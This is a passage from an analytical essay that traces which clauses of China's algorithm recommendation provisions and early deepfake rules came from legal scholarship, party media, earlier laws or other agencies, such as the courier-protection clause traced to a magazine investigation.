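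Chinese and foreign research both cover risk and legal regulation. The Chinese topics also include market supervision, competition between algorithms, recommendation algorithms and finance, with leading words such as "pricing algorithm", "collusion" and "information cocoon". The foreign topics include data security, explainability, discrimination and social media. Zhang Tao and Wang conclude that Chinese scholars concentrate on specific market and recommendation problems, while foreign scholars write more about personal data and the technology itself. They also find that most Chinese authors were social scientists who rarely worked with computer scientists.

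They do not discuss one difference that bears on the algorithm recommendation provisions. One foreign topic consists of words such as "workers", "platform work" and "labor". None of the leading words in the nine Chinese topics concerns work, yet Article 20 of the provisions protects couriers and other platform workers. The absence of work from the Chinese topics fits Sheehan's account of where that protection came from. The evidence is limited, because labour sociologists who wrote about couriers may not have used any of the three search terms.

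The comparison has other weaknesses. Zhang Tao and Wang kept 70 per cent of the Chinese articles they found but only 14 per cent of the English ones, saying only that they removed irrelevant work. Filtering one set more strictly could by itself produce differences between the two sets of topics. They also treat the American Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 as a law, although Congress never passed it. The Chinese sample includes articles written after the rules, and the Personal Information Protection Law is among the leading words of one topic, so the results partly reflect scholars' reactions to legislation.

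Zhang Tao and Wang also use the three stages, putting research on risk "before", research on platforms and markets "during", and legal regulation "after". The researchers, not the model, imposed this order on the topics. Zhang Tao and Ma had done much the same with intelligence work three years earlier, which suggests that the scheme can easily be applied to almost any material.

### False content, data leaks and ideology after ChatGPT

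Most information-science researchers who studied ChatGPT wrote about its uses. Ma and Lian (2024), in *Research Landscape of ChatGPT in the Field of Information Resources Management*, reviewed 219 Chinese papers and concluded that ChatGPT had mainly helped the field to develop. They list legal regulation and national security among the areas it affects. Another review, *信息资源管理领域生成式人工智能* (2024), sorted 154 papers into six themes, none of which is risk or regulation. The themes include library services, digital humanities and user behaviour.

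The most concrete study of harm was *生成式人工智能治理行动框架*, by Zhu Yu, Chen Guanze, Lu Yongrong and colleagues (2023). They reviewed 472 cases in the AI Incident Database, an international collection of news reports about harm from AI, and kept 61 that they judged to involve generated content. Three people coded each case for type, cause, victim and response, and a case could receive several codes. Of the 73 codes for type, 60 were for "malicious" information, such as discrimination, infringement and extortion, and 13 were for false information. The most common causes were deliberate misuse (38 per cent of the codes) and immature technology (28 per cent). Companies accounted for 72 per cent of the responses and governments for 15 per cent.

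The "malicious" category includes accidents, such as an Amazon speaker that played pornographic audio when a child asked for a song. Some cases do not involve generative AI. One concerns Facebook software that labelled a video of Black men as primates, and another concerns a model that overestimated the criminal risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Discrimination is the largest type, with 18 codes, but it would be smaller if Zhu and colleagues had left such cases out.

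Data leaks barely appear in their count. Illegal data collection was coded once, for the South Korean company ScatterLab, which had trained its chatbot Lee Luda on users' private conversations without consent. News reports miss leaks that nobody noticed, so the count is weak evidence of how common leaks are. Other information scientists thought regulation should focus mainly on data. According to *如何走出AIGC的"科林格里奇困境"* (2024), strict European regulation, cautious Chinese supervision and American self-regulation all have limits. It recommends that regulators check data compliance throughout the life of a system and adjust as the technology changes. The "Collingridge dilemma" in its title is the problem that a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do.

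This literature differs most from the law journals on ideological security, meaning the protection of the official value system. Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong (2024), in *"再塑造"与"高风险"*, expect generative AI to make ideological attacks harder to resist and false information harder to trace, and to give capital more influence over public opinion. They want several kinds of organisation to share supervision and the state to guide public opinion better. Li Jiahong, Huang Jia and Gu Juxian (2024) of the National University of Defense Technology, in *自然语言处理中的价值观渗透问题*, describe how values could reach users through a chatbot. For instance, the training data may carry them, and a model that readily admits its weaknesses may make users less guarded. Their method is descriptive, so it cannot show that anyone's values changed.

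Zhu and colleagues cite an actual case from 2017, when two chatbots in China, Turing Robot's BabyQ and Microsoft's XiaoIce, gave answers that the researchers class as contrary to socialist core values, and Tencent took its chatbot offline. As the regulator of online content, the CAC probably didn't need a journal to point out this danger.

### Has any official source credited this work?

No known drafter, official text or interview credits these information-science articles with any part of the three rules. The rules cite only laws and regulations. The scholars do not claim credit either, although Zhang Tao and Wang describe the first and third rules at some length and had good reason to mention any contribution. An uncredited briefing is still possible, because Chinese ministries seldom say whose articles they have read.

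Where the direction of borrowing is visible, scholars borrowed from the regulator. Zhu and colleagues take their definition of generative AI from the CAC's April 2023 draft and present their framework as fitting the state's thinking to some degree. Zhang Tao also worked on a 2023 study that calculated how similar the topics of Chinese algorithm policies and research papers were, but such a calculation cannot show which came first.

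*总体国家安全观视角下的人工智能生产方式风险应对*, an article on AI risk and national security, has the closest institutional link to the regulators. Two of its three authors, Cai Chiyu and Liu Zhi, worked at the State Information Center, which belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission, one of the seven agencies that signed the generative AI measures. The article appeared in November 2023, three months after the measures took effect.

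## How can a journal article reach a Chinese regulator?

The CAC wrote its three algorithm rules mostly in private, and it published no list of what its officials had read. Sheehan's 2024 paper gives the fullest account of the process, using a method he calls reverse engineering. He broke the finished rules into terms and requirements, then searched state media, committee documents and company reports for the origins of each. He also interviewed advisers who had taken part in the drafting. The documents can show that an idea was circulating before officials adopted it, and the interviews can sometimes show that the drafters had it in mind. The method works less well for advice that scholars gave privately. Because it starts from the finished rules, it also misses most of the scholars' proposals that officials rejected.

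### How does the CAC draft a rule?

One of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus writes the first draft of a rule. The CAC has limited in-house expertise in AI law and engineering, so it turns to universities, think tanks and companies. According to Sheehan, it may consult over a hundred experts on a single rule, through informal exchanges, workshops and commissioned reports. Some give only general ideas or feedback, while others write parts of the text. Officials sometimes set up a formal drafting group of experts (专家起草小组 or 专班), but they do not always publish its membership.

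Which bureau drafts a rule matters to scholars because the bureau's head may already have trusted experts, or may prefer engineers to lawyers. The final texts do not name the lead bureau, so Sheehan looked at which one collected comments on each draft. He concluded that the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law (网络法治局) probably drafted the first two rules, and the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau (网络安全协调局) the draft on generative AI. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because one office can collect comments on a text that another wrote. If he is right, law professors may have had easier access to the drafters of the first two rules than to those of the third.

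The bureau's text then goes through several rounds of comment. Sheehan thinks the first two rules followed this sequence:

1. The other bureaus of the CAC comment.
2. Other ministries and agencies comment.
3. The CAC publishes a draft, and companies, scholars and ordinary citizens can respond.
4. The ministries comment again on a revised version.
5. The CAC issues the final text, sometimes with other ministries as co-signatories.

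The public comment period comes late and leaves officials little time. An executive meeting of the CAC (国家网信办) approved the algorithm recommendation provisions on 16 November 2021, about seven weeks after comments closed, according to the order that opens the official version. The generative AI measures were signed two months after comments closed. A scholar with a new idea probably had a better chance earlier, while the bureau was still deciding what the rule should contain.

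### Where do academics fit in the "policy funnel"?

In both his papers, Sheehan describes Chinese AI policy as a funnel with four layers. He calls the first "real-world roots", meaning the economic, social and technological conditions that create a need for a rule and limit what officials can do. ChatGPT prompted the generative AI measures, and the limits on officials included China's standing in AI and its prospects for economic growth.

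The second layer is Communist Party ideology and Xi Jinping's own views, which determine what counts as a problem. In 2018, for example, Xi said that China must ensure AI is safe, reliable and controllable, but he did not give officials a method for doing so. Sheehan sees no sign that Xi worked on the details of the rules, since state media did not describe him as directing them.

Academics belong to the third layer, the "world of ideas", along with journalists, think tanks, AI scientists and corporate lobbyists. They debate problems and solutions within political limits, since officials will not consider a proposal that contradicts Xi's stated wishes. But Sheehan found the debate on AI unusually open, perhaps because the subject is technical and new, and ministries had not yet developed interests to defend. In the last layer, the party and state bureaucracies write these ideas into regulations.

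A professor whom the CAC asks to write a passage works in the last two layers at once. This makes the influence of a journal article harder to trace, because the professor can bring an idea directly into the drafting. The article is then evidence that the idea existed, but officials may never have read it.

The funnel helps sort evidence but cannot prove a link between an article and a clause. Sheehan stresses that ideas move back and forth between the layers and that the layers' order and importance vary, so almost any history of a rule would fit it. He wrote in 2023 that provisions often originate in the work of think tanks or academics, but the two origins he documents most fully in the later paper are the magazine article about couriers and a report by a company's research institute.

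### Through which channels does advice reach officials?

The most direct channel is for a scholar to help draft the rules. Sheehan spoke to advisers who had worked on the algorithm recommendation provisions, and they told him that the magazine article about couriers had prompted the protection for platform workers. He does not name them, so readers cannot compare their publications with the clauses they drafted.

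Ministries also appoint standing advisers. The CAC occasionally announces groups of legal advisers to the whole organisation, and the Ministry of Public Security has a legal advisory committee on cybersecurity. An appointment is good evidence that officials value a scholar's opinion, but it does not show which rules the scholar worked on.

Invited briefings can leave a more precise record. According to Wuhan University's notice *Professor Huang Zhixiong made a special report for the International Cooperation Bureau* (2018), Huang, a law professor there, briefed that bureau of the central cyberspace office (the CAC under its party name) on 30 March 2017. He discussed the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study by international experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. A similar notice about algorithms would be strong evidence of access, but Huang's briefing was not about algorithms.

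The CAC can also commission work from an institution. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association of companies, universities and state bodies, to set up a committee on AI and online content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology led the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In its first year it studied recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and software for detecting banned content. It ran workshops with platform companies and drafted technical standards and a pledge of good conduct for firms to sign. Sheehan learned this from a slide deck the alliance put online. He thinks the committee let the CAC learn about the technology and try out possible rules, but he does not trace any clause to it.

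Scholars without connections can submit public comments. DigiChina published an English translation of the first draft on the day the CAC released it, so foreigners could also follow the debate, but the submissions are harder to follow. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Zeng had to infer the likely content of comments on the generative AI draft, which closed on 10 May 2023, from public statements by companies and lawyers. Comparing the draft with the final text shows what changed but not who asked for it, and the request may have come from another ministry. Sheehan attributes a late clause on monopolies to the market regulator, which signed only the final version.

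Expert interpretations work in the opposite direction, since scholars use them to explain a finished rule to companies and the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China published one example, *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, on 3 March 2022, two days after the first rule took effect. It is the English version of the official commentary on that rule. It praises the rule as the first of its kind in the world but also recommends refining the filing system, so an interpretation can include advice for the next rule.

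Scholars have also drafted whole laws as proposals. In 2024 a group of universities and a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences were circulating rival drafts of a national AI law. Both drafts came too late to influence the three rules, because the earliest version of either appeared in August 2023, the month the generative AI measures took effect.

### What is known about Zhang Linghan's role?

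Zhang Linghan is the scholar most likely to have brought ideas from the law journals into the rules. Her 2019 article on algorithmic power is a standard reference. Sheehan names her among the notable contributors to China's debate on AI governance, along with Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Liang Zheng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, but he does not say that any of the four drafted a rule.

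According to her page at the China University of Political Science and Law, Zhang has taken part in legislative consultations on several laws and regulations covering AI, algorithms, data and platforms. She also sits on the Ministry of Public Security's legal advisory committee on cybersecurity and on an expert committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Both ministries signed all three algorithm rules, so they probably commented on the drafts, and Zhang could have advised them as well as the CAC. But the page doesn't name any of the three rules or give dates for her committee appointments.

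TIME's *Zhang Linghan* (2024), an entry in the magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI, goes much further, crediting much of China's progress on AI regulation since 2021 to her influence. Its evidence is her committee seats and consultation work, which her university also lists, so it adds little independent support. It also counts the 2024 draft AI law as progress, though academics from seven universities wrote that draft as a proposal. The record supports the claim that Zhang advised officials on rules of this kind, but it does not connect her to any clause.

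### How can influence be told from coincidence?

Because so much of the advice is private, the best approach is to ask the same four questions about each clause and consider the answers together.

**Did the idea appear in print before the draft?** An article published after the CAC's draft could have influenced only the changes between the draft and the final text. A stricter cut-off for the first two rules is December 2020, when the party's Central Committee named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the subjects for future legislation, because after that any scholar could guess what was coming. Publication dates are also imprecise, since a manuscript can circulate for months before a journal prints it. Even an article that predates the draft may not be the first source of an idea. In September 2017, before most of the law-journal articles on algorithms appeared, the website of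 the party newspaper People's Daily was already publishing criticism of recommendation algorithms for creating "information cocoons".

Similar wording in an article and a rule is useful evidence of influence only if the wording is unusual. Sheehan could trace "algorithmic recommendation" back through state newspapers because they had seldom used the term before late 2016. "Black box" and "discrimination" are too common for a match to mean much. A stronger sign is a clause with the same structure as a scholar's proposal, such as the same duty, trigger and exception.

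**Does a drafter confirm it?** A drafter's confirmation is the best single piece of evidence, and it exists for the courier clause. Still, one adviser out of a hundred may know only part of the story, and scholars benefit from claiming credit. An adviser's silence is weak evidence either way, because advisers may not be free to talk.

An idea in a regulation may have come from an older law, a foreign proposal, a journalist, a company or another ministry. The duty to let users switch off personalised recommendations, for example, had earlier versions in Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law and Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, according to a commentary translated by CSIS. In another commentary from CSIS's collection, an IT professional notes that people abroad had already proposed the off switch, along with algorithm audits and ethics reviews. A Chinese article that recommended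 an off switch in 2020 would therefore be weak evidence of influence, even though it predates the rule. Scholars may have influenced the older laws, but that would need separate evidence.

### Two ways to be misled

A scholar who helped write a rule is not an independent supporter of it. If the same person advises on a text and then publishes an article explaining it, the article will agree with the rule, and a later reader may mistake it for the rule's source. Zhang's work combines these roles. The newsletter Geopolitechs recommended her analysis of a newer rule on AI-generated content and, in the same passage, praised her contribution to regulatory consultations. The newsletter's writer calls her a close friend.

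An interpretation is good evidence of how the regulator wanted people to understand a rule, but it counts as a drafter's confirmation only if its author is known to have helped draft the rule. The CAC's March 2022 commentary cites Article 19 for both the grading of algorithms and the protection of older users, although grading is in Article 23 of the final text. Its author may have worked from an earlier version, but this would not prove inside knowledge, because the draft had been public since August 2021.

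The other mistake is to credit scholars with ideas they took from officials. Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024) discussed the case for a national AI law in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a symposium in Beihang University's social-science journal. Zhang's contribution takes its main slogan, on using good governance to promote good AI, from a speech Premier Li Qiang gave at Davos that January. Zheng Zhifeng cites the State Council's 2023 plan to prepare an AI bill, and Cheng Ying calls AI legislation a major decision of the party leadership. If the state passes such a law, these articles will seem to have predicted it, although the scholars already knew officials wanted one.

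The scholarship still had substance, because the contributors disagreed about what the law should contain. Zhou described a system in which activities on a "negative list" would need a licence, other providers would file once they had enough users, and the rest would do neither. Officials had chosen the subject, but Zhou's group had worked out who should file. Scholars may well have influenced such details more than the decision to regulate, so the four questions are more useful for single clauses than for whole rules.

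## What did scholars contribute to the algorithm recommendation provisions?

The party press, not legal scholars, put recommendation algorithms on the CAC's agenda between 2016 and 2018, in a campaign against a single news app. By the end of 2019 the CAC had written rules on the subject. Scholars could still have shaped individual clauses of the algorithm recommendation provisions, and the tests of timing, wording, drafters' testimony and rival sources help show where they did.

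### Toutiao and the missing editor

Toutiao (今日头条, "Today's Headlines") is a news app that uses an algorithm to choose each reader's stories. ByteDance, which later created TikTok, launched it in 2012, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine Caijing that Toutiao simply matched people with what interested them and did not need an editor-in-chief. His remark was badly timed, because Xi Jinping had recently demanded that official media serve the party.

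Sheehan describes the party's reply in the state press. On 23 December the People's Daily ran an editorial that rebutted Zhang without naming Toutiao, arguing that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms. From 18 to 20 September 2017 the newspaper's website published a daily attack on recommendation algorithms. The writers blamed the algorithms for spreading vulgar content, shutting readers in information cocoons and harming authors, and finished by asking the government to improve its regulations.

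In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its social news channel with one that promoted the party's message. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app. Zhang publicly apologised and promised to bring the algorithms into line with national values.

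Some of the complaints were fair, particularly those about misleading medical advertisements. But Sheehan thinks the party mainly objected to losing control over which stories people saw. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for giving a story prominence, but Toutiao had handed that decision to software. A legal commentary, translated by CSIS, later used Toutiao as an example to explain the information cocoon.

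### The 2019 content rules and the December 2020 outline

The CAC issued two sets of rules on online content in late 2019. The November rules, on audio and video services, banned the use of deep learning to make or spread fake news. The December rules, on the "ecosystem" of online content, sorted information into kinds that platforms should promote, resist or remove, and applied this scheme to personalised feeds. Platforms also had to use human intervention to keep lists of popular topics politically acceptable. The December rules required platforms to respect users' right to choose, but did not define what that meant.

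Much of the 2021 text came from earlier rules on online content. Articles 6 and 11 of the provisions require platforms to spread "positive energy" and to present acceptable content on front pages and hot-search lists. Article 9 refers providers to the content ecosystem rules on harmful information. Graham Webster's notes in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) match the ban on algorithmic fake news in Article 13 with Article 11 of the 2019 audio and video rules.

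The phrase "mainstream value orientation" (主流价值导向), which the provisions use twice, came from Xi. In January 2019 he called for using this orientation to steer algorithms, as quoted in Wan Xinrong's *用主流价值导向驾驭算法的内在动因、本质透视与实践路径* (2024). The drafters therefore did not need legal scholars to suggest the goal, though Xi did not say how platforms should pursue it.

In December 2020 the party's Central Committee published an outline for building a "rule of law-based society" by 2025. It called for legislation on a long list of internet problems, including recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan sees this as a success for the CAC, which had spent three years establishing itself as the regulator for both. The outline settled that there would be a rule but left its content open, so scholars had their best chance to influence it in the months before the August 2021 draft.

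### The off switch, tags and explanations

Article 17 of the provisions gives users the right to turn off algorithmic recommendations, control over the tags a platform attaches to them, and an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests. Scholars had called for individual rights against algorithms well before August 2021, so they could have influenced the article, but its wording can be traced to statutes.

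Article 17 requires platforms to offer users either an option "not aimed at their personal characteristics" (不针对其个人特征的选项) or a button that turns recommendations off. The quoted phrase comes from the E-Commerce Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, the second of which passed a week before the CAC published its draft. The button had a precedent in a national standard on personal information security that took effect in October 2020. The standard required news services to let users leave or close personalised display, and recommended giving users control over the tags used for it. An IT professional whose commentary CSIS translated would have preferred the European approach to cookies, under which a site must ask first. The drafters kept the Chinese model, in which personalisation stays on until the user objects.

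DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) lets users demand an explanation if they believe that an algorithm has had a major influence on their interests. This right also came from the Personal Information Protection Law, whose October 2020 draft used almost the same words, including the test of what the person believes. An Jincheng later complained that Article 24 of the finished law was too general and left key questions open. The provisions largely kept this weakness, since they do not define a major influence or set a standard for the explanation.

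Legal scholarship is more likely to have influenced Article 16, which requires providers to publish an algorithm's "basic principles, purposes and motives, main operational mechanisms". This duty resembles the plain-language description that Xu Feng, and then Tan and Fan, proposed before the draft. But Article 16 omits much of what they wanted companies to disclose, including an algorithm's risks. European data protection law already required companies to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, so the idea may have come from there. No drafter has named either paper, so scholarly influence is plausible but unproven.

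### What changed between August and December 2021

The August draft came closest to the law journals' concerns, but part of that language was cut. Article 10 of the draft banned "discriminatory or biased user tags". The official final text, published by the CAC (国家网信办), bans only tags made from illegal or harmful keywords. The CSIS legal commentary defends the deletion on the grounds that "discriminatory" was too broad and vague to enforce. That is a fair point about drafting, but the CAC could have defined the term, and discrimination was one of the dangers lawyers discussed most.

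The final provisions also weakened the transparency requirement. The August draft required platforms to make their rules for searching, ranking and pushing content more transparent and understandable, and let the CAC fine those that did not. Under the final Article 12, platforms are only "encouraged" to do this, and neither penalty article covers it. Article 12 also encourages platforms to remove duplicate items and break up runs of similar ones. These are ordinary recommendation engineering techniques, so the idea probably came from companies or their engineers, although the commentary presents it as a remedy for information cocoons.

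The final text weakened some user rights and strengthened enforcement of others. The draft let people revise their tags, while the final text lets them only choose or delete them. The draft also let people demand that a provider improve or remedy the situation. The final text instead requires the provider to explain and bear responsibility "according to law". The CAC's draft left violations of the off switch and the right to an explanation to other laws, but the final provisions set their own fines for both and raise the maximum fine from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan.

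Several of the CAC's deletions removed or softened duties for which it could not point to a statute. Given the limits on departmental rules, the drafters had good reason to stay close to existing legislation. This would also have worked against scholars' more original proposals, which were less likely to have support in an existing statute. This explanation is an inference, since the CAC has not given its reasons.

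Most additions to the August draft came from within the state. The final Article 7 requires companies to set up ethics reviews, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) singles out in its commentary as new since August. Nine party and state bodies, including the CAC, had asked for such reviews in guidance on algorithms issued on 17 September 2021, during the comment period. Article 19, on older people, lists travel, medical care, shopping and official errands, the same areas the State Council covered in a November 2020 plan to help older people use smart technology.

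The drafters also reworded Article 8's ban on models that lead users into "high-value" spending, replacing "high-value" with "excessive". The official commentary still quotes the August wording.

### Unreasonable price differences

Chinese scholars had written a good deal about sellers who charge regular customers more, a practice popularly called 大数据杀熟. Article 21 bans it by forbidding platforms to use people's preferences or trading habits to impose "unreasonably differentiated treatment" on price or other terms. The provisions don't include the popular name or the remedies scholars had proposed, such as a committee to review pricing algorithms.

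The legal language is much older than the debate about algorithms. The Anti-Monopoly Law of 2007 already banned dominant firms from unjustified "differentiated treatment" on "trading prices and other trading conditions" (交易价格等交易条件). The Personal Information Protection Law applied almost the same words to automated decisions in August 2021. Between the two laws, according to legal commentary from CSIS, the tourism ministry imposed a ban on online travel firms in August 2020, and the antitrust guidelines of February 2021 covered dominant platforms. The CAC then extended the ban to any provider that sells to consumers.

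Public anger also explains the timing. In a survey published by the newspaper group Nandu in November 2020, 73 per cent of respondents opposed the practice. Reuters (2021) reported that the Chinese Consumer Association had criticised internet companies earlier that year for misusing personal data and "bullying" people into purchases, and that state media had repeatedly called for regulation. Scholars may have helped persuade the legislature or the antitrust authorities, but the CAC could have written Article 21 without drawing on legal scholarship.

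Between August and December, the drafters added a requirement that platforms protect consumers' "right to fair trading", a term from consumer protection law. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces that law, had joined as a signatory by then and is the most likely source of the change.

### The monopoly clause

Sheehan credits the same agency with Article 15, which bans using algorithms for monopoly and unfair competition. The agency was running a campaign against the largest platforms at the time. Webster's notes also link the clause to the agency's role.

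The clause was less new than Sheehan suggests. Article 13 of the August draft had already banned unfair competition and "self-preferencing" (favouring one's own products in a ranking). The December text dropped self-preferencing, a term that neither of China's main competition laws used. It added bans on monopoly and on obstructing the normal operation of services that others lawfully provide. The wording of the obstruction ban closely follows Article 12 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as revised in 2017. This supports Sheehan's explanation, because the market regulator enforces that law and would naturally use its language.

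The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology may also have wanted the clause. In September 2021 it told platforms to stop blocking links to one another's sites, and it signed the final text. Either way, the clause came from bargaining between agencies. Chen Canqi's call for stricter antitrust enforcement against platforms that abuse algorithmic power came out in 2023, too late to influence the clause.

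### Delivery riders and Article 20

Academic research most clearly influenced Article 20 of the provisions, which protects workers who are assigned jobs by an algorithm. Labour sociologists did the research, and the public learned of it through a magazine.

By 2020 about six million people delivered food in Chinese cities, mostly for Meituan and Ele.me, which together held about 98 per cent of the market. The companies' algorithms assigned orders, chose routes, set delivery times and calculated pay. Sun Ping, a sociologist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had studied the relationship between riders and these algorithms since 2017. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) gives this affiliation, but Sheehan's 2024 paper mistakenly gives the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a separate institution. The other sociologist Sheehan names is Zheng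 Guanghuai (郑广怀) of Central China Normal University, whose name he misspells as "Guanghai".

Sun described riders' speeding, red-light running and riding against traffic as a "counter-algorithm" (逆算法). Riders broke the rules because they could not otherwise meet the delivery times the system set. If those times create the danger, punishing riders will not remove it, and a regulator has to look at the software. Sun had also argued that the government was still in the early stages of regulating platforms, and that the algorithms therefore mainly followed the logic of capitalism.

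On 8 September 2020 the magazine 人物 (Renwu, "People"), which belongs to a state-owned publisher, ran a long investigation called "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System". It drew on interviews, Sun's research and police figures. It reported that in the first half of 2017 an average of one rider in Shanghai was killed or injured every two and a half days. An Ele.me rider in Shanghai estimated that obeying traffic rules would halve the number of orders a day. According to Chuang (2020), a journal on Chinese labour and politics that translated the article into English, the investigation took six months, and the original post on the social network Weibo received 3.16 million views.

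The companies reacted to the article within a day. Meituan gave riders eight more minutes of flexibility, and Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer, which critics saw as shifting the burden to the customer. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) reported the changes two days after the article appeared. State television criticised the platforms, and one of its best-known presenters asked them to treat riders as people rather than machines. The timing helped, because the government was about to crack down on the country's largest technology companies. Sheehan and Du doubt that any official ordered the article, and think censors might have considered it too inflammatory a few years earlier.

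The official response came in July 2021:

- On 7 July the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay.
- In mid-July eight central bodies led by the labour ministry issued guidelines on workers in "new forms of employment". Pekingnology's *(New) labor rules for gig workers & Big Tech in China* points out that these also covered ride-hailing drivers, truck drivers and online marketers.
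- Later that month the market regulator, the CAC and five other agencies told food platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" when they set riders' targets, and to choose a "moderate algorithm" (算法取中) instead.

The August draft of the provisions followed a few weeks later, with the worker clause as Article 17. The clause was therefore written before the public comment period, although Sheehan's account can give the impression that the CAC added it after the draft. In December the drafters moved the clause to Article 20 and specified that platforms must protect workers' rights to pay and to rest.

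Article 20 covers algorithms for "order allocation, composition and payment of remuneration, working hours, rewards and penalties" (订单分配、报酬构成及支付、工作时间、奖惩). Its wording comes from the labour ministry's guidelines, which list the same items in the same order. The guidelines also include piece rates and the platform's commission, and ask companies to consult unions or workers' representatives and publish the result, none of which is in Article 20. CBL's *Guidelines for the Protection of Gig Worker Rights*, an English translation, highlights this duty to disclose how algorithms assign work.

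Unlike the other clauses, this one has an origin that Sheehan's unnamed advisers confirmed. They credited the Renwu article and the outcry over it, and did not mention the sociologists. The evidence for the scholars' contribution is therefore the article itself, which used Sun's analysis to explain why riders were getting hurt. Sun had studied riders since 2017 with no visible effect on the CAC's 2019 rules, but the CAC drafted a clause within a year of the article. Publicity made officials act on the explanation that the research had supplied. Officials responded very differently to riders who organised on their own behalf, and police often detained strike leaders.

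Labour lawyers had a smaller part in this. Zhao Hongmei (2021), in *平台从业者收入相关权益的法律保护*, found that legal research on platform workers had mostly concerned their legal status, with little specialised work on protecting their income. Article 20 leaves status aside and regulates the algorithm, whoever the worker's employer is. The July guidelines did address status, recognising workers whom a company manages but who do not fully meet the test for employment. Ye Zi (2021), in *推动新就业形态积极发展*, quotes the labour scholar Zhang Chenggang welcoming this as an innovation on the old division between employment and ordinary civil contracts.

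The clause is weak because the provisions set no fine for breaking it and leave violations to other laws, some of which apply only to employees. On 12 November 2021, four days before the CAC approved the provisions, Workers' Daily reporters watched riders queue for lunch orders in Beijing's financial district. In *被算法“驱赶”的外卖骑手，何时能从容跑单？* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2021), a rider with nine orders to deliver says the last ten minutes are a sprint, often against the traffic and through red lights. Each late order cost the rider three to seven yuan.

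### The likeliest source of each provision

| Provision | Likeliest source | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Promote mainstream values (Arts. 6, 11) | Party press campaign, Xi's 2019 phrase and the CAC's 2019 content rules | Strong: same wording, and Article 9 refers to the earlier rules |
| Ethics review (Art. 7) | Nine-agency guidance of September 2021 | Fair: the duty appeared in the guidance before the final text |
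| Avoid repetitive feeds (Art. 12) | Platform engineers; cocoon debate in the press | Weak: inferred from the technical vocabulary |
| Ban on monopoly and obstruction (Art. 15) | Market regulator, possibly with the industry ministry | Fair: late signature and wording from competition law |
| Describe the algorithm to users (Art. 16) | Law journals or European data protection law | Weak: earlier proposals, but only a partial match |
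| Off switch and explanation (Art. 17) | E-Commerce Law and Personal Information Protection Law | Strong: near-identical wording |
| Control over tags (Art. 17) | National standard in force from October 2020 | Fair: same idea, different wording |
| Protection of older people (Art. 19) | State Council plan of November 2020 | Fair: same areas of life |
| Protection of dispatched workers (Art. 20) | Renwu article, drawing on labour sociologists; wording from the July 2021 guidelines | Strong for the article, from the drafters' own statement; indirect for the sociologists |
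| Ban on unreasonable price differences (Art. 21) | Antitrust and personal information law, with public pressure | Strong for the wording; scholars' part unproven |

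## What did scholars contribute to the deep synthesis rules?

Scholars had less visible influence on the deep synthesis rules than on the algorithm recommendation provisions. Officials took up the subject because of a face-swap video and an app, and the name "deep synthesis" came from a technology company. Most of the main duties had already appeared in earlier laws and rules. The CAC consulted legal scholars while drafting but did not name them.

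### Face swaps and the Civil Code

The word "deepfake", a blend of "deep learning" and "fake", spread in late 2017 from the username of a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces. The Chinese equivalent, 深度伪造, means "deep forgery". In February 2019, Sheehan recounts, a Chinese user known as Face Change Bro (换脸哥) posted a clip from a 1994 television drama with the actress Athena Chu's face replaced by that of another star, Yang Mi. Viewers argued about copyright, actors' incomes and AI ethics. Within two days he had deleted the clip and apologised.

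In April 2019, legislators working on China's Civil Code added a ban on infringing a person's likeness by forging it with information technology. They explained that "some ministries" had asked them to deal with face-swapping. Sheehan dates the adoption of this change to June, but it became law only with the Code itself. Programmer DD's *How AI Deepfakes Threaten Privacy and What Law Is Doing About It* reports that the National People's Congress passed the Code on 28 May 2020 and that it took effect on 1 January 2021. The ban is in Article 1019. Article 1023, which WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces in English, extends the same protection to a person's voice.

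Both articles belong to the Code's separate book on personality rights. Law professors had argued for years over whether the Code should have such a book, so scholarship helped create the book that now contains the ban. According to the legislators, though, ministries requested the ban itself.

In August 2019 an app called Zao let people put their faces on actors' bodies in films and music videos. It needed a few selfies and about ten seconds, according to KrASIA, and within days it was the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. WeChat, the country's main messaging app, soon stopped users from sharing Zao's videos, citing privacy. Journalists asked the CAC's deputy director about regulating the app, and in November the CAC issued its rules on online audio and video with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator. According to *Fighting Fakes*, the CAC warned that such technology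 could create "political risks" and harm national security.

These rules banned fake news made with deep learning and introduced the duty to label synthetic media. Sheehan thinks they were probably a rushed response to the outcry over Zao, since they were vague about what they covered and what a label should look like. TechNode (2019) expected more detailed standards to follow.

### How "deepfake" became "deep synthesis"

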